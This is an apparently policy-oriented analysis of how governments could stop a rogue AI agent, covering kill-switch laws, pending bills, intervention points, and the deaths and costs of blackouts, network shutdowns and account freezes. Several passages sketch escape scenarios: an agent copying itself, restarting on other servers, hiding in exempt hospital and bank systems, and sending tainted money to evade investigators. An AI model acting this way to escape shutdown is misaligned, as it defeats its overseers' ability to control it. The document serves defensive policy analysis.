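The table compares these routes. The June and Canadian figures come from real events, and the others are rough estimates that assume officials already know what to cut.

| Target | Legal route | Who decides | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server | The cloud company's terms of service | The company | Minutes to hours |
| Hosted American model | Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Under 5 hours after the June letter |
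| American networks | Section 706 | President | Hours to order, perhaps a day or more to carry out |
| British network or service | Section 132 | Minister, through Ofcom | Hours to days |
| Foreign operator's money | US sanctions | President and Treasury | Hours once officials have prepared the case, otherwise days or longer |
| Bank accounts in Canada | Emergencies Act | Federal government | One day to the order, about a week for the freezes |
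| A particular server or account | Court order | Judge | Hours to days |

Even an order that takes four hours may be too slow against an agent that can copy a very large model in 19 minutes. Cutting off electricity is no easier, since Colgan and colleagues concluded that officials would probably have to go to court if the companies refused to help. Time spent identifying the AI or arguing over the evidence would add to every delay in the table.

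### Six places to stop a running AI

*The Law of Stop*, by Israeli law professor Oren Perez, examines whether laws written specifically for AI do any better. It identifies at least six places where someone could interrupt a running agent. There are several because an agent's model and the program that carries out the model's instructions often run on different companies' servers.

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
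|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The program may still carry out earlier instructions |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The program may switch to another tool |
| The program's server | That company or its cloud provider | The program can restart elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
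| Computing hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | The cut may destroy records that investigators need |

Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems already in operation. The EU's AI Act provides for a stop button on high-risk systems, but no public authority may press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, so it is unclear which of them should act first.

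The survey found no instrument in force that covers the servers an agent runs on, the computing hardware or the power supply. It left out general emergency laws, so governments may still have power over this infrastructure. However, they would have to rely on older laws such as section 706, whose reach is uncertain.

The lack of any duty to cooperate may be just as serious. Containing the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008, depended on voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers. One participant later said the group could not force anyone to do anything, because they would quit. Stopping an AI agent could require similar cooperation within minutes, and no instrument in the survey provides for a halt at several places at once.

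Legal authority is also of little use without a technical way to stop the system. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 AI incidents and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly technical capacity for agents and physical machines, and mostly legal authority for information-based harms such as deepfakes and fraud. Publicly reported incidents are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that a law on rogue agents should first require companies to build and test a way to stop them.

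### Proposals in Congress and Britain

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, end a customer's access, suspend a particular pattern of use or shut the whole system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. The bill was still in committee in September, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*

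The bill would not have helped in Colgan and colleagues' example, where the model's original developer controls neither the agent nor the rented servers. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, went further by requiring some operators of computing clusters to be able to shut them down. Its shutdown requirement for developers covered only the copies of a model they still controlled, so it excluded downloaded weights.

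Two broader proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes fines and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

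Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives these details, citing the news outlet Politico.

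The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the objection that American systems would overwhelm the country anyway. This objection is fair against a switch that works only on British developers, but weaker against a power to disconnect British data centres, which could be running a foreign model.

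| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Does it reach infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House, not law | No, only large developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, with the bill still to come | Apparently not, it is aimed at frontier developers |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in the Senate, not law | Apparently not, it is aimed at releases by developers |
| Anthropic's draft | Shared with lawmakers | Apparently not, it is aimed at models |
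| British kill switch | Rejected by the government | No new power, though section 132 covers networks |

If Congress passed all the American proposals, the government could stop hosted models more predictably than it did in June, but it would gain little power over open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

### Standing powers and the fear of abuse

Governments have often used cut-off powers against their critics. Egypt and Iran shut down the internet during protests, and democracies have imposed narrower cut-offs. In August 2011, San Francisco's regional rail operator turned off mobile service in several stations to disrupt a protest over a police shooting. In May 2024, France blocked TikTok in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia during riots. France's highest administrative court ruled the block unlawful in April 2025, more than ten months after it ended.

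The June order raised a similar suspicion, that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. An official told Axios, however, that no other model had reached Mythos's level. The evidence does not prove that the order was a punishment, but the order set no public standard against which anyone could check the government's motives.

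The episode is also the best argument for a standing power. The government had no law for stopping a dangerous model, so it used an export law, and its order barred some of the engineers who might have fixed the problem. A specific law could set out what evidence is necessary, who decides and how a company gets its model back. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

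*The Law of Stop* proposes letting an agency order computing providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a particular activity during an emergency. Each order would give reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short time and set conditions for resuming. The companies could ask for a prompt review. They would also need a way to confirm that an order was genuine, since in one test an agent deleted its own files at the request of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

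Courts can review a cut-off promptly without delaying it. American law lets the attorney general authorise emergency surveillance of suspected foreign agents at once, as long as the government applies to a court within seven days. An official could likewise order a data centre to disconnect named servers immediately and justify the order to a judge the next day. A mistaken order would then leave a few customers without service for a day or two. Disconnecting the whole country would do far more damage in the hours before a judge could act, and a government facing protests would be much more tempted to use that power.

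A high threshold for ordering a cut-off, like the one in Anthropic's draft, protects companies from arbitrary orders. But an agent that has just begun to spread may not yet pose a provable risk of killing 50 people, and that is when disconnecting a few servers would work best. A lower threshold would make sense for a brief order against named machines, with stronger evidence required to extend or widen it.

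Companies may also be too slow to act on their own. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is easy, because a shutdown disrupts their business and helps their competitors. Many of the AI laws that Perez surveyed still let the company decide whether the danger is serious enough to justify a shutdown.

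## Collateral damage compared with the AI activity halted

Cutting power, networks or payments also harms people who have nothing to do with the AI. Researchers have estimated the deaths from several blackouts fairly carefully. Estimates of the cost of internet shutdowns are much rougher, and the evidence on closed bank accounts is mostly individual cases.

### Deaths from power cuts

Blackouts rarely appear on death certificates, so researchers estimate excess deaths. They use data from earlier years to predict how many people would normally have died over the same days, then subtract that from the actual number. This method includes deaths from heart disease or missed treatment, but it can't identify which deaths the blackout caused.

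New York City lost power in August 2003, and some districts had none for more than a day. Anderson and Bell (2012) modelled the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. During the blackout, accidental deaths rose by 122 percent (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 287) and deaths from disease by 25 percent (12 to 41), or about 90 extra deaths in total. Mortality did not dip afterwards, so the blackout had not simply killed people who would have died within days anyway.

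Texas is harder to interpret because its grid failed during a severe winter storm. The state counted 246 storm deaths, close to two thirds from hypothermia and 8 percent from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Svitek (2022). BuzzFeed News (2021) used weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019 to predict a normal week and left out deaths from COVID-19. It estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978, in the week ending 20 February 2021 alone. The official count is lower, probably because it includes only deaths that someone connected to the storm. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply that week, and doctors could easily have attributed those to existing illness.

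Two comparisons suggest that the outages, and not just the cold, killed many of these people. KUT (2021) reported no spike in deaths in neighbouring states that had the storm without widespread outages. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared 231 Texas nursing homes that lost power or water with the other 943. Losing either was associated with a death rate about 0.13 percentage points higher (0.03 to 0.23). This comparison can't separate the effects of losing power and losing water, but a power cut can cause both.

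*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that 167 more people than expected (range 28 to 300) died in Spain on the day of the April 2025 blackout and the two days after it. The weather was mild. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the excess deaths. Portugal had no clear increase. Officials had confirmed only seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, half of them from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires. For their estimate, Konstantinoudis and Riou trained three models on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 and used the one that best predicted deaths in the first months of 2025, excluding the week of the blackout.

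The Spanish figure is less certain than the other two. Over the whole week, the estimated excess shrank to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with a range that included zero. The blackout also interrupted Spain's electronic death notices for several days, so a government that cut the power deliberately might not learn the death toll until after it had decided whether to continue.

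| Blackout | Conditions | Excess deaths | Range | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | Hot, up to a day or more | About 90 | Not given for the total | About 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Severe cold, up to several days | 702 | 426 to 978 | About 24 |
| Spain, 2025 | Mild, about ten hours | 167 | 28 to 300 | 3 to 4 |

The Texas rate includes deaths from the storm and counts residents who kept their power. A blackout of about a day across the whole United States would kill roughly 1,200 to 3,800 people at the Spanish and New York rates. A three-day blackout would probably be much worse because medical batteries and generator fuel would run out.

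### What internet shutdowns cost

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. The estimate covers only lost revenue from phone and internet services, according to the OECD statement that Werthein (2011) reposted as *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services*. It leaves out losses to tourism, online shopping, and the call centres and other outsourcing firms that earned Egypt about $3 million per working day from foreign customers. The OECD also warned that the shutdown would make it harder for Egypt to attract foreign companies (Associated Press, *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says*, 2011), though the revolution under way would have deterred many of them anyway.

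The most quoted estimate of what Iran's 88-day internet cut cost in 2026 comes from Afshin Kolahi of the country's Chamber of Commerce. He put the direct cost at $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect losses at about twice that, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). RFE/RL also reports indirect losses of up to $80 million a day, but Iran Press News treats $80 million as the total. The full daily cost could therefore be up to $80 million or up to $120 million, depending on which account of his estimate is correct.

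Two other figures for Iran seem to support the direct estimate, but they may not be independent of each other. Ameri (2026), in *Iran*, quotes an economist who gives the official daily loss as $37.7 million. Iran Press News reports that an online calculator run by NetBlocks, the monitoring group, gives $37.4 million. These figures are so close that the official one may well come from the calculator or something similar.

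NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* produces hypothetical estimates. It partly follows the method Brookings (2016) used to estimate the cost of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries, which scales the size of a country's digital economy by the length of the shutdown. The tool also raises some older inputs by 10 or 20 percent a year. At 20 percent, a figure grows to about two and a half times its size in five years, whatever happens to the economy. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) calls the Brookings method "back-of-the-envelope" and notes that it does not measure actual local losses. The paper compares places on either side of a shutdown's boundary in India. This gives better evidence, but the method can't be used for a national shutdown because no comparable area stays online.

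In Iran, the war makes the cost of the shutdown even harder to measure. At Kolahi's rate for direct losses, the 88-day shutdown cost $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. Knox (2026), in *Iranian experts estimate economic losses from Operation Epic Fury at $280 billion*, reports war losses about a hundred times as large, so the shutdown could have cost several times more or less than Kolahi estimated without a noticeable difference in national statistics.

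Some losses also outlast the cut. A gamer in Isfahan told the Associated Press that his YouTube and Instagram audience had collapsed and that he had been "erased from the algorithm". Others had sold their equipment to survive. Nobody seems to have estimated how many people die because a shutdown stops them from, for instance, reaching a doctor or getting a warning of an air strike.

### Bystanders who lose bank accounts

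Closing accounts has probably killed far fewer people than blackouts, but it often harms people who weren't the intended targets. In 2014 the bank HSBC told a London mosque and the Ummah Welfare Trust, a Muslim aid charity, that it would close their accounts because they fell outside its "risk appetite". In 2015 a Californian bank stopped serving companies that carried much of the money Somalis in the United States sent home to relatives. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that about two thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and about 6 percent of the charities had lost an account.

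No government had ordered these closures. Banks face large fines if they miss a criminal, and dropping a whole type of customer is cheaper than investigating each one. Banks might react the same way if told to stop rogue AI agents, for example by refusing small online businesses that make many automated payments.

Account freezes aimed at named people also affect their families. In its ruling on the Canadian protests, the Federal Court pointed out that someone who took no part in them could lose access to household money held in a joint account.

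An attacker can deliberately get innocent people's accounts blocked. After the US sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, somebody used it to send small sums to celebrities and other strangers, and some cryptocurrency services then blocked the recipients. A rogue AI could send tainted money to thousands of people to make its own accounts harder for investigators to identify.

### A test for whether a cut is worth making

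A simple test compares the expected benefit of a cut with its cost. Let p be the chance that the emergency is real, H the harm to expect from it without a cut, r the share of that harm the cut would avert, and C the cost of the cut. Without a cut, the expected loss is p × H. With one, it is p × H × (1 − r) + C, because people bear the cost of the cut even if the alarm is false. The cut is worth making when it lowers the total:

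p × H × r > C

A 30-day network cut at Iran's direct daily cost of $30 million to $40 million gives a C of $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Suppose r is 0.2. This value is only illustrative, since nobody has measured r in a real AI emergency. Then:

p × H > $0.9 to $1.2 billion ÷ 0.2 = $4.5 to $6 billion

If officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the threat is real, the harm it would do must exceed $45 billion to $60 billion. Indirect losses of twice the direct cost would triple both thresholds, and deaths would raise them further. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so 100 deaths would add $1.3 billion to C, more than the direct cost of the whole month.

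A richer country would lose much more. A 2016 study estimated that a complete shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, according to Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. For the roughly 340 million people in the United States, that is about $800 million a day, or $24 billion for 30 days. With r at 0.2, p × H would have to exceed $120 billion. This threshold is probably too low, because $800 million is less than 1 percent of what the American economy now produces in a day.

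The test should also compare the network cut with the next best option. Suppose disconnecting a few data centres would avert 15 percent of the harm at little cost, and an Iranian-style network cut would avert 20 percent. The network cut then adds only 5 percentage points, so p × H must exceed $18 billion to $24 billion to justify it.

### Why offline models weaken the case

The share of AI activity that a cut stops can be very different from r, which depends on whether the dangerous part stops. A network cut can stop almost all of a country's use of hosted models, but most of that use is harmless, and losing it counts toward C.

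For a network cut, r is roughly the share of the harm that depends on the network multiplied by the share of that harm the cut prevents. If 40 percent of the harm depends on the network and the cut prevents half of it, r is 0.2. If better local models reduce the network-dependent share to 20 percent, r falls to 0.1. Shops, banks and families still lose as much from the cut, so C stays the same and the threshold doubles.

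| Share of harm averted (r) | p × H must exceed | H must exceed if p is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.8 to $2.4 billion | $18 to $24 billion |
| 0.2 | $4.5 to $6 billion | $45 to $60 billion |
| 0.1 | $9 to $12 billion | $90 to $120 billion |
| 0.02 | $45 to $60 billion | $450 to $600 billion |

Even harm that seems to depend on the network may continue during an internet shutdown. Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace, said some of the worst cyberattacks on the country had happened during its shutdowns, RFE/RL reports. He was criticising the shutdown and gave no figures, but the attackers could already have been inside the network or used a connection the authorities had left open.

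A regional blackout would stop most home computers, so its r could be high against copies hidden on them. Its r would be low against an AI in data centres with generators, but elderly people who lost power at home would face the same danger in both cases.

### The levers compared

The table uses the precedents where they exist. It assumes that responders have already decided to act, though that decision could take longer than the cut itself.

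| Lever | AI activity halted | Activity left | Time to take effect | Harm to others | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down one data centre from inside | Everything on its servers | Copies elsewhere | Minutes | Its customers lose service | Restart within hours, with some lost work |
| Ordering a company to withdraw a hosted model | All use through that company | Downloaded or stolen copies | Under 5 hours in June 2026 | Users lose the model | Technically easy, but took 18 days |
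| Switching off listed homes by smart meter | Desktops at those addresses | Laptops, batteries, unlisted homes | Up to a day for thousands of homes | Households on the list by mistake | Power returns within hours |
| Regional power cut | Most home computers | Sites with generators or solar panels, copies outside the region | Seconds for desktops, a day or more for data centres | 3 to 24 deaths per million people in past blackouts | Power returns in hours or days, the deaths are permanent |
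| National network cut | Most use of foreign hosted models, and agents' actions abroad | Local models, agents on domestic networks | 20 minutes to over a day | $30 to $40 million a day directly in Iran | Connections return quickly, customers may not |
| Worldwide internet cut | Unknown | Local models, copies on surviving networks | Perhaps a day or more | No precedent, surely far above any national cut | Unknown, and repairs would need the internet |
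| Freezing an agent's money | Its purchases | Prepaid, owned or hijacked computers | Minutes to freeze, up to months to stop the agent | People with shared or wrongly identified accounts | Days in Canada, years for WikiLeaks |

The least harmful cuts require the most information, because someone has to know which server, company or account to cut off. Regional, national and worldwide cuts require less information but harm more bystanders. In many emergencies, an extra day of tracing the AI would therefore do more good than an extra day of blackout, as long as the AI is not spreading faster than investigators can trace it.

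Connectivity figures, such as the fall to about 1 percent of normal that Aceto and colleagues report for Iran, are a good measure of how many people lost access, which accounts for most of the collateral damage (C). Because one surviving connection could be enough for an AI, the same figures are a poor measure of the AI activity halted (r).

### Whether exemptions solve the problem

The usual reply to concerns about this damage is that a government can exempt hospitals, emergency services and others who would suffer most, which is reasonable for network cuts. Iran kept domestic banking and shopping online during its longest shutdown, which must have made it considerably less damaging than the cut in January, when the domestic network went down too.

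Exemptions work less well for electricity, because many of the people at risk are not in hospital. In New York City, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighbourhoods the figure is nearly 17 percent, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. A feeder that serves 1,000 average households would supply about 76 such households. Exempting every feeder with such a household would exempt almost the whole city. The utility could instead leave individual smart meters on, or the city could hand out batteries, but both need an up-to-date list of patients before the emergency.

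Exemptions also tend to go to people with influence. On 10 March 2026, Iran's government spokesperson said the state would provide opportunities to "those who can carry our voice further". Five days later, while millions of Iranians were offline, the foreign minister gave an American television interview over Zoom and said he had access because he was their voice (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Under pressure, the government then gave unrestricted SIM cards to some professions. Iranians on X asked why some groups kept their access if security required the cut, according to Digital Impact Lab. Any government that granted exemptions would face the same question, and each new exemption would make the next harder to refuse.

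The greatest difficulty in stopping an AI this way is that it can keep running on systems exempt from the cutoff. Hospitals and banks have large servers, many outside suppliers and often old software. They rent computing from the same cloud companies as everyone else, so keeping a hospital's records online may mean keeping a whole data centre online. A rogue agent that expected a cutoff would have good reason to get into these systems beforehand.

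Exemptions therefore lower both C and r, and they make the cut easier to justify only if C falls by a larger proportion. Suppose they halve the cost of the 30-day cut to between $450 million and $600 million. If r falls only from 0.2 to 0.15, the threshold for p × H drops to between $3 billion and $4 billion. If the AI moves into the exempt systems and r falls to 0.05, the threshold rises to between $9 billion and $12 billion, twice the threshold without exemptions.

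Exempting specific functions from a shutdown is safer than exempting whole organisations. A hospital needs electricity for ventilators and a way to call ambulances, but its servers may not need a fast internet connection. Voice calls and short messages would meet much of its need for communication and could not easily carry a large model's weights, although they could still carry instructions to an AI agent. Hospitals would have to practise working this way beforehand.

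### The case for a last resort, and the case against

The case for keeping blunt cuts available depends on how large H could be. If an AI threatened to kill all 8 billion people, and each life were valued at only $1 million, H would be $8,000 trillion. With r at 0.2 and the American cost of $24 billion, a 30-day network cut would pass the test even if the chance of a real emergency were as low as 1 in 67,000. If the cut averted only 1 percent of the harm, a chance of about 1 in 3,300 would be enough. No plausible correction to the cost estimates would change this conclusion much.

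On this view, uncertainty about p is not a good reason to wait, because a country can recover from an unnecessary month offline but perhaps not from an AI that has escaped for good. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty under international law to act against the threat of extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about its probability. They apply the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious and irreversible harm.

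Their proposal, however, is to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous. The principle applies much less obviously to a shutdown, which can itself cause irreversible harm. bne IntelliNews quotes Abolhassan Firouzabadi, the former head of Iran's cyberspace authority, comparing the loss of internet access to the loss of water, electricity and gas. A long blackout across a continent would certainly kill many people, to reduce a danger that might not exist.

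Another problem with the calculation using 8 billion lives is that a government that acted on any 1-in-67,000 chance of extinction would have to consider a shutdown after almost every serious AI incident. Hostile states, criminals or an AI could exploit this by faking an emergency so that the government disconnects its own country. A ruler who wanted to silence protesters could also justify a shutdown by citing a tiny risk that nobody could disprove.

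The better objection is that H is largest when the AI is very capable and has spread widely, which is also when a blunt cut is least likely to work. Such an AI would have found the generators, the exempt networks and the offline machines, while the people hunting it would have lost their phones and software updates. In that case r could be close to zero, or negative if the cut hurt the defenders more than the AI. If r is negative, a larger H increases the expected loss from the cut.

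The objection seems stronger than the case for a month-long national network cut, but it does not rule out every blunt cut. If investigators know that most copies are on home computers in one region and that the AI needs several more hours to spread, a short blackout there could have a high r. Before anyone argues about the size of H, officials should have to explain which machines a cut would stop and what responders would do in the meantime.

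Brief shutdowns also cost much less. Six hours of Iran's network shutdown cost about $7.5 million to $10 million directly, so even with r at 0.02, p × H would only have to exceed $375 million to $500 million to pass the test. Most of the benefit may come in those first hours, while an AI is still copying itself, but costs add up every day the shutdown lasts. Officials could repeat the test before each extension, counting only the harm that the next day offline would avert and its cost.
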